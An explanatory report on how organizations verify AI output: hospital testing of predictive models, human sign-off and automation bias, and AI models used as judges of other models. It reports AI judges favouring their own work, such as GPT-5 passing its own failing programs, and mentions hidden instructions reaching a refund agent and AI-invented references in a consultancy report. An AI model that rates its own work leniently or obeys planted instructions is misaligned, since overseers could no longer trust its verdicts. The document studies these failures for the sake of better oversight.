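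Most of the uses in the study were also close to code, where many mechanical checks are available. The researchers expect both problems to be worse in work with fewer such checks, such as setting requirements.

### Which hospitals test AI on their own patients

Hospitals provide the best evidence on testing outside software. For years they have used predictive AI to estimate risks, such as a patient deteriorating or missing an appointment. In national surveys, hospitals report what share of these models they have evaluated with their own data.

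A model that worked elsewhere can fail on a hospital's own patients. This happened with the software company Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also raised an alert for 17% of the stays without sepsis. These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model would have detected 22 of those cases, missed 44 and raised around 160 false alarms.

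Doctors using the model didn't discover this in their daily work, because they saw one alert at a time and had no count of the patients it missed. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, cites the model to argue that hospitals must test AI on the patients they will use it for.

Many hospitals now check the predictive AI they use. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a federally funded American Hospital Association survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, 57% had evaluated them for bias, and 58% had checked them after putting them into use. Hospitals with more support did much more of this checking.

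| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested most models for accuracy | Tested most models for bias | Checked most models after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Using the leading supplier of patient-record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
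| Using other suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The share of hospitals that tested for accuracy differed by 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, but by only 9 between large and small hospitals. A small hospital in a system may be able to use tests and specialists that the system pays for once and shares among its members. The comparison doesn't prove this, because system members differ from independent hospitals in other ways, including their software. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, describing a study of the 2023 data, reports that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test.

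The gap also grew between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals testing most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members, while it went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

These figures probably make hospitals' checks look somewhat better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the rest, hospitals that take testing seriously may have been more likely to reply. The survey also records whether a hospital tested its models but not whether the tests were any good. About 15% of the hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy.

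Some hospitals adopted generative AI without having consistently evaluated their predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 46.7% carried out all three kinds of evaluation on most of their models, and 32.6% did not carry out any of the three on most of their models. Of that second group, 28.2% already had generative AI in their patient-record software, or about one in eleven of all the hospitals using predictive AI.

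*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI by 2025. The 2024 survey counted only AI built into patient-record software, and by that narrower measure use rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with whether the patient developed sepsis, but if a note leaves out a symptom, nothing else in the record may reveal the omission. The 2024 testing figures therefore can't show how well hospitals check the generative AI that most of them now use.

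### Large companies have more agents and similar worries

Organizations with money and staff can still lack good checks. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, run by the market research firm Vanson Bourne. The article doesn't say who paid for the survey, but the only executive it quotes on the results runs Avanade, a technology consultancy.

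For each of five types of AI, more than half the respondents said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. About 45% believed their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Among companies with revenue below $5 billion, 90% needed better ways to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of larger companies.

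The 45% and the 84% of British businesses that reported some checking can both be accurate despite the apparent conflict, because a firm can check some of its output while individual employees skip the check. The British businesses were also mostly much smaller and used few agents. Managers may also answer differently when asked what their organization does than when asked what they suspect their colleagues do.

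Deloitte, which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. Only 21% said their organizations had mature governance for agents, which Deloitte describes as including clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record each action. The other 79% may have some of these controls, including logs.

The interviews in *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) are more reassuring. They were conducted for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, with practitioners at 25 organizations in 11 countries. None of the organizations gave agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents where they could check the outcome and where errors were limited or reversible, and many made agents stop at set points for a person's approval. The group included AI developers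 and is too small to represent organizations in general. The interviews are still compatible with the larger survey, since an agent can act without routine review and still have limits on what it may do.

### Lab practice beside typical practice

Nobody has surveyed labs and adopters with the same questions, so the gap can't be expressed as a single number. The table compares what frontier labs have published, mostly about the Claude Code team, with the closest evidence on adopters.

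| Check | Frontier lab | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Automated tests run on every change, and past incidents become new tests for the AI reviewer | 76% of hospitals in systems and 41% of independent ones test most predictive models on their own patients, according to Chang and colleagues |
| Reviewers | Several agents examine each change, and a person must approve changes to sensitive parts | 82% of respondents told LeadDev that people review most or all AI-generated code, but 14% had clear, consistent standards, as Kerner reports |
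| Logs and measurement | The team tracks approvals, waiting times, incidents and reverts | 22% track bugs that reach users, as Kerner reports; 21% have mature agent governance, according to Deloitte |
| Staged release | Employees get a change first, then volunteers, then everyone else | No comparable figure; small UK firms often adopt AI by informal trial and error, according to DSIT |
| Rollback | Engineers can turn off a feature or revert a change | No comparable figure; the organizations that Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama describe favor tasks with limited or reversible errors |
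| Outside evaluation | Groups such as METR examine models and company claims, subject to redactions | No comparable figure; hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model before any independent test, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Anthropic chose to write about the Claude Code team, and other teams at the labs may be less thorough. The adopters range from hospitals to software companies, and some may test as carefully as a lab does.

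The gap is smallest for reviewers, since most adopters have a person who looks at the work. It is much larger for the information that person needs to decide what to check and to know whether the review catches mistakes. A manager at the retailer may read every refund the AI proposes and still not know whether she catches 90% of the mistakes or 10%.

### One narrow use needs less, within limits

An adopter can reasonably reply that it doesn't need most of the checks in the lab's column. A frontier lab has to test a model that strangers will use for almost anything, and Anthropic's engineers have tens of thousands of code changes a day to check. A shop that uses AI only for refunds needs to know whether the AI handles them properly. It can leave testing the model on chemistry or cyberattacks to the developer, as long as the shop's own system gives the model no way to do harm in those areas.

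The reply is strongest for the most common uses. The UK Business Data Survey found that businesses used AI most often for researching information, followed by summarizing material or drafting reports and letters. An employee who knows the subject can usually judge a draft letter by reading it, and a bad draft wastes a few minutes. Building a test set for such letters could take more time than it would save by preventing mistakes.

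Whether a test set for refunds is worth building depends on volume. Suppose, using invented figures, that one takes 40 hours to build at $30 an hour, or $1,200, and lasts a year. If the shop handles 300 AI-processed refunds a month, the test set costs about 33 cents per refund. If it handles 20 a month, the cost is $5. If 2% of refunds are wrong, each mistake costs $50 and the tests let the shop prevent half of them, the shop saves 50 cents per refund. That justifies the test set for the busier shop but not for the quieter one, which would do better to have someone check all 20 refunds each month.

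However, a narrow purpose doesn't make a use safe. The sepsis model had only one task and still missed two-thirds of the cases. The argument fails when the people using the AI can't see its mistakes, as when a model fails to flag a sick patient or wrongly refuses a customer who never complains. In those cases, even a small adopter needs to test the model on its own records or have someone else do it.

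An agent with a narrow purpose can also receive unrestricted input. A refund agent reads whatever customers send, including forged receipts and hidden instructions, so the shop can't assume that next month's requests will look like last month's.

Organizations also rarely stay with one use of AI for long. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI for at least one of 16 listed purposes used it for an average of 9.4. If the retailer starts using AI for product descriptions, stock orders and job applications as well as refunds, it will need to work out for each use who can spot a mistake and how much harm it would do.

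## Does it work to have a person approve each output?

A person who approves every AI output will catch some errors, and in good conditions most of them. A small organization should work out how much time its reviewers need and what share of the errors they catch before it relies on their approval.

### Fifteen hours to read one day's replies

Suppose the retailer's AI drafts 300 customer replies a day, and an employee needs three minutes to check each one against the order record. Checking them all would take 15 hours a day, so two employees would do almost nothing else.

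If 2% of a day's 300 drafts are wrong, six are bad. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors stops 4.2 of them on average, and 1.8 go out. Over 250 working days, about 450 customers would get a wrong reply that a person had approved. In general, with N outputs, an error rate of e and a catch rate of c, the average number of errors that get through is N × e × (1 − c).

At $30 an hour, the checking costs $450 a day, or about $107 for each error it stops. It saves money only if those errors would have cost the shop more than that on average. Refunding a $9 mug by mistake costs far less, but promising the wrong delivery date for a hotel's order of 60 lamps might cost more.

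A busy organization will be tempted to have its reviewers read faster. One employee with five hours to review 300 replies has a minute for each. If her catch rate falls to 40%, 3.6 of the six bad replies go out each day, though all 300 are still recorded as approved by a person. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 294 correct replies, she adds about three errors a day, more than the 2.4 she stops.

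Three minutes is a modest allowance. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft note. Replies to customers closely resemble doctors' replies to patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to such messages, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those before sending them, and did not consistently save time. Drafts from newer models may need fewer edits, but someone still has to read each draft to know whether it needs any.

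### Why people miss errors they could have caught

A catch rate of 70% would change from week to week, partly because of automation bias. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In a 2010 review summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will stop checking the one that usually turns out fine.

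This makes a fairly reliable AI hard to supervise. A reviewer who rejects one draft in four is regularly reminded that reading catches errors, but at an error rate of 2% she reads 49 good drafts for every bad one. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The reviewer has a similar problem, although reading a letter is a different task from searching a picture.

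Attention can also lapse quickly. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after driving itself for just under 20 minutes. That was long enough for its operator to have become complacent, according to an article in The Parliament Magazine.

Fluent writing probably adds to the difficulty. Clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes in a careless colleague's letter give the reader a reason to check the facts, but a language model's wrong replies read as smoothly as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text increases automation bias, but says none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

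Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't on the page, such as the replacement lamp that an employee promised by phone.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

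The physicians given flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The scores are averages over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

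*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that shows how trust builds up. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

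Showing an AI's sources can help or mislead a reviewer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions alone, then saw an AI's answer to each with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

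What they did when they disagreed with the AI depended heavily on the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The right-hand column covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its sources look better. Still, the physicians read the sources, as a careful reviewer should, and a source that seemed to fit could lead them to abandon a correct answer.

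Other experiments have found less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong, because the 560 include assessments where it was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. Good advice led the experts to correct a wrong judgment only 29 times, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good.

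The most reassuring result comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial in which pathologists read slides with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, close to the error rate in the retailer's example. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 readings. Of those, 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. These specialists had the slide in front of them and could reach a diagnosis without the AI.

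But the radiologists also had the images in front of them, and they did far worse. The experiments differed in their tasks, their participants and how the AI presented its advice, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. The retailer therefore can't use the catch rate from any of them to estimate its own.

### When the error is a pattern

Some errors, such as discrimination, don't show up in any single output. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

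These overseers went against the AI nearly half the time, but their disagreements didn't correspond to the bias. An employee who approves rejections one at a time sees a plausible reason for each. To notice that the AI rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, she would have to count the rejections across hundreds of files, which sign-off doesn't require.

Adding a person may also make the result worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

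Those experiments used older models, but later trials suggest the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial from this year in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A reviewer adds most when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a colleague promised on the phone.

### Software reviewers who slowed down

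The largest study of real reviewers found something different from the experiments, which suggest that a large volume of AI output would lead reviewers to approve work without properly checking it. The study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the two Harvard economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not.

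The November version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms through August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sets out its main results. After a firm adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests (proposed code changes) | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
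| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Reviewers also commented more on each change, and the study's August version reports that they sent a larger share back for revision. This suggests that the longer wait wasn't only a sign of busy reviewers. Firms also moved people to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping, but retracted the claim after reading the study.

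The results are limited as evidence about sign-off. The estimates are still changing, and the August version, with data through March, put the rise in pull requests at 23%. The firms studied pay to analyze their engineering, so they are probably better organized than most. The study counts bug reports, which give little indication of how serious the bugs were, and it has no data on outages. People still did most of the reviewing, but automated tests and AI reviewers may also have caught some of the bugs, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools.

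*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

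A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and the share of changes that the firm had to revert didn't rise. He et al. warn, though, that many defects don't lead to a revert. The two studies are compatible, because an average over 655 firms can include some whose reviewers stopped reading. The company in the second study had a public target for output but none for the depth of review, which may explain part of the difference.

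The larger study's reassuring results may not apply to the retailer. A code change can wait another day for approval, but a customer with a broken lamp wants a prompt answer. If the shop can't let the queue grow, it has to add reviewers, send fewer AI drafts or read each one less carefully. The reviewers at the 655 firms were also already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews.

### More drafts than the organization can use

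Even when reviewers keep their standards, their pace limits what the organization gains from AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents saved 180% more sets of code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

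Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the stages that people still do, including review and launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with equal weights, finished output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is what the AI produces, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by 24%. If A grows without limit, Y still rises by only 26%. But if H also rises by half while A is at 2.8, Y rises by 80%.

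The study doesn't separate review from testing, polishing and the other human stages, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Still, it gives managers a reason to spend the time AI saves on the later stages. Demirer recommends something similar in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article. At the retailer, an employee who no longer writes replies could check them, which would be a better use of the saved time than generating another hundred drafts.

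### A signed-off report with invented references

Specialist firms with paying clients can also approve bad work. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report assessed the government's automated system for penalizing welfare recipients. Deloitte had delivered the report as finished work, and the department had accepted it.

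That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found around 20 errors. They included a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic works that didn't exist. One reference named a law professor whose work Rudge knew as the author of a book outside the professor's field, and Rudge saw at once that something was wrong.

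Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a generative AI system but did not say that the AI had invented the references. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The public record doesn't show what Deloitte's reviewers read or how long they had. They may have checked the argument closely and assumed that somebody else had checked the footnotes. Checking whether a cited book exists is mechanical, and a search of library catalogs would have exposed the nonexistent ones in minutes. The people signing off could then have spent their time checking whether the real sources supported the claims, which Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests is harder.

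### What makes sign-off real

Human review can remove most errors when the reviewer knows what the output should contain. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert. General training in AI helps reviewers less than knowing the subject, as the physicians in Pakistan showed.

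The reviewer also needs to see what the AI saw, and ideally more. For the lamp, she needs the order, the photograph, the returns policy and the notes of any phone calls open beside the draft. If she has to search four systems for them, she'll skip it when she's busy.

An organization can first decide how long each review should take, then send only as many outputs for sign-off as its reviewers have time for. At three minutes each, one employee with five hours a day can approve 100 of 300 replies. The other 200 have to wait, go to a second reviewer or take effect under some other form of authorization. If the employee approved all 300 at a minute each, the organization would not notice that it had to choose among these options.

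Developers whose review load has grown give similar advice. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. The strategies developers rated most helpful were for the organization to support and resource review, and for code authors to do more checking before submitting. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Review capacity is already the top bottleneck for 45% of respondents in the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, so relying on people to read faster is unlikely to be enough.

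A reviewer must also be free to reject outputs. If her manager counts approvals per hour, every rejection makes her look less productive. Woodruff points out that approval times fall both when review improves and when people stop reading, so they can't be used to distinguish the two. The rejection rate is more informative. The shop's reviewers handle 6,000 replies in 20 working days, and at a 2% error rate, about 120 of the replies are bad. If reviewers rejected none in a month, it would be more likely that they had stopped reading than that the AI had become much better.

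Warnings can direct reviewers' attention to the cases that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received AI recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the benefit depends on the ratings being accurate.

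None of these measures shows what share of errors reviewers catch, but a manager can find out by planting some. Airport security has long done this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. The retailer could add five bad drafts a day to the queue and set the system to hold them back even if a reviewer approves them. The drafts should contain mistakes the AI actually makes, such as a wrong amount, another customer's name or a missing promise.

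After 20 days the shop would have planted 100 errors. If reviewers caught 70 of them, their catch rate would probably be between 60% and 78% (a 95% confidence interval). With only 30 planted errors and 21 caught, the range would be 52% to 83%, too wide to show whether a change in procedure had helped.

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors got through. If reviewers correctly rejected 84 real drafts that month and catch 70% of errors, there were about 84 ÷ 0.7 = 120 errors, of which about 36 reached customers. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, the number that reached customers is between 24 and 55.

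Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones because people tend to plant obvious mistakes, so the test may overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. Reviewers will also read more carefully if they know about the test, but the shop should tell them anyway, since it can maintain that extra care by continuing the test. The results are most useful when the shop separates them by type of error. If reviewers catch 95% of wrong names but only 30% of missing promises, asking them to concentrate harder on promises is unlikely to help much. The shop would do better to require staff to enter every promise in the order record, where both the AI and the reviewer can see it.

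## Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can read every output for very little money, and it will catch errors that a busy employee would miss. It will also miss many errors for the same reasons that the first AI made them. An organization needs to know how many errors the second AI misses before relying on it, and only people who know the work can find that out.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

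An AI reviewer is a model that judges the output of another model or another copy of itself, a method researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". An early paper on the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), proposed having a model pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the basic setup as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes an output x and a supplied context C and returns a verdict ŷ. A fact missing from both x and C can affect the verdict only if the model learned it in training.

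To have the reply about the broken lamp checked, the retailer would first write an instruction, such as "Check this draft before it goes to a customer." It would then add criteria: the refund matches what the customer paid, the draft promises nothing that the returns policy rules out, and no other customer's name appears. It would supply the customer's message, the photograph, the order record and the policy as evidence. For each criterion, the model would return "pass", "fail" or "can't tell", with the line of evidence it relied on.

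Simple verdicts like these are almost as informative as finer scores. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers out of 10. Measured against human scores, its ten grades distinguished only three levels of quality.

The shop also needs a rule for when to send drafts to a person, for example whenever a draft gets a "fail" or a "can't tell". Suppose the shop now gives its AI harder requests, and 15 of the 300 daily drafts (5%) are wrong. An AI reviewer that flags 80% of bad drafts and passes 95% of good ones would flag 12 of the 15, along with about 14 good drafts. The other three bad drafts would go out unread. An employee could read the 26 flagged drafts in about 80 minutes, compared with 15 hours for all 300. Nearly half of the flagged drafts would be bad, which should help her stay alert.

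The shop could also send her the drafts on which the model reports low confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that models' more confident answers were generally more accurate, but that their stated confidence was often far too high. On questions with images, all eight models were overconfident, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by nearly 60 for the worst. Confidence scores can therefore help decide which drafts to read first, but a draft with a score of 90% may have much more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

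The AI's share of the checking costs little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), about 5,000 verdicts cost roughly $2 to $20, depending on the model. At those prices, checking 300 drafts a day against five criteria each would cost roughly 50 cents to $6, far less per item than the $15 to $25 that Anthropic charged for Code Review to check a code change.

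### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Checking is similarly easier for an AI reviewer when a criterion reduces the job to a comparison. To write the lamp reply, the first AI had to find the order, apply the policy and choose its words. The reviewer only has to compare the refund in the draft with the $180 in the order record.

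Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the reviewer has to solve the original problem to know whether the answer is right. For example, deciding from a photograph whether a courier broke a lamp is as hard for the second AI as for the first. In Choi and colleagues' test with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 40% of other models' wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. When the key was wrong, answers that matched its mistake counted as correct and right answers counted as errors. The marking therefore overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key and underrated stronger ones. A small organization that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one may get some of the same effect.

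### How often AI reviewers agree with experts

The method gained its early reputation from a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In newer measurements, agreement varies widely with the kind of work. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three fast, lower-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same written criteria and compared their verdicts with existing human verdicts.

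| Work judged | AI verdicts that matched the human label | Human raters who matched the other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Students' chemistry answers, pass or fail | 76–79% | no figure |
| Health chatbot replies, pass or fail | 70–80% | no figure |
| Long answers to everyday questions, graded | 65–72% | 55% |
| Whole conversations with a chatbot, graded | 47–57% | 65% |
| Language learners' essays, graded | 14–30% | 51% |

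Matching an exact grade is harder than matching a pass or fail, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But the essay result is still poor compared with the human raters, who put 36% of their grades in the top two levels. None of the three models put more than about 4% there. More expensive models and more reasoning did not change the study's main conclusions.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, though they formed this explanation after seeing the results. An employee at the retailer may know that regular customers get a replacement without sending a photograph. If nobody has written that down, an AI reviewer will flag every reply that offers one on those terms. However, Decider, a specialized judging model from Perplexity, matched the essay grades 51% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another. The researchers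 can't explain why it did so much better.

AI reviewers also seem better at noticing whether something is present than at judging whether a claim is supported. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a Qwen model agreed moderately with experts on whether a literature review covered the expected papers (correlation 0.55), but did poorly at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes. Experts ranked the human-written drafts first, while the model rated them far below those by GPT-5.2.

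A high rate of agreement with an expert doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is useful. If 5% of drafts are bad, a model that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time but catches none of the bad drafts. An organization should instead ask for the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of bad work it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good work it passes.

### Whether a model favors its own work

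Many organizations will use the same model to write work and to check it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

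On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven other models did. The difference was 2.94 places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding them doesn't prevent it. But physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show whether a model or the seven others ranked its answers more accurately.

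*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failing program as passing when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on that benchmark, so the ratio describes a small number of mistakes, but those mistakes matter to a team that uses GPT-5 to both write and review its programs.

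Some of this apparent self-preference may have little to do with favoritism. A model that gets a question wrong is probably a poor judge of anyone's answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

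Roytburg and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o, so their percentage may not hold for current ones. Ansari and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, favoritism and question difficulty. The retailer's bad draft gets through either way, but the remedy depends on the explanation. Another company's model wouldn't favor the model that wrote the draft, but it would help much less if it found the same questions difficult.

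When an AI compares two drafts side by side, its verdict can also depend on which draft comes first. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested older open models and found that swapping the order of two answers reversed the verdict in 55% of cases. The retailer can avoid this by having each draft checked separately against the criteria.

### Different models, same mistakes

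Kim and colleagues' main finding is that models often make the same mistake. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get two independent opinions.

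Studies from 2026 have measured what this does to a panel of AI reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

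where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. The best single model did about as well as the panel, and when all nine agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer.

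Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models on similar tasks and found it was still worth only about two votes by this kind of measure. Replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, less similar ones raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

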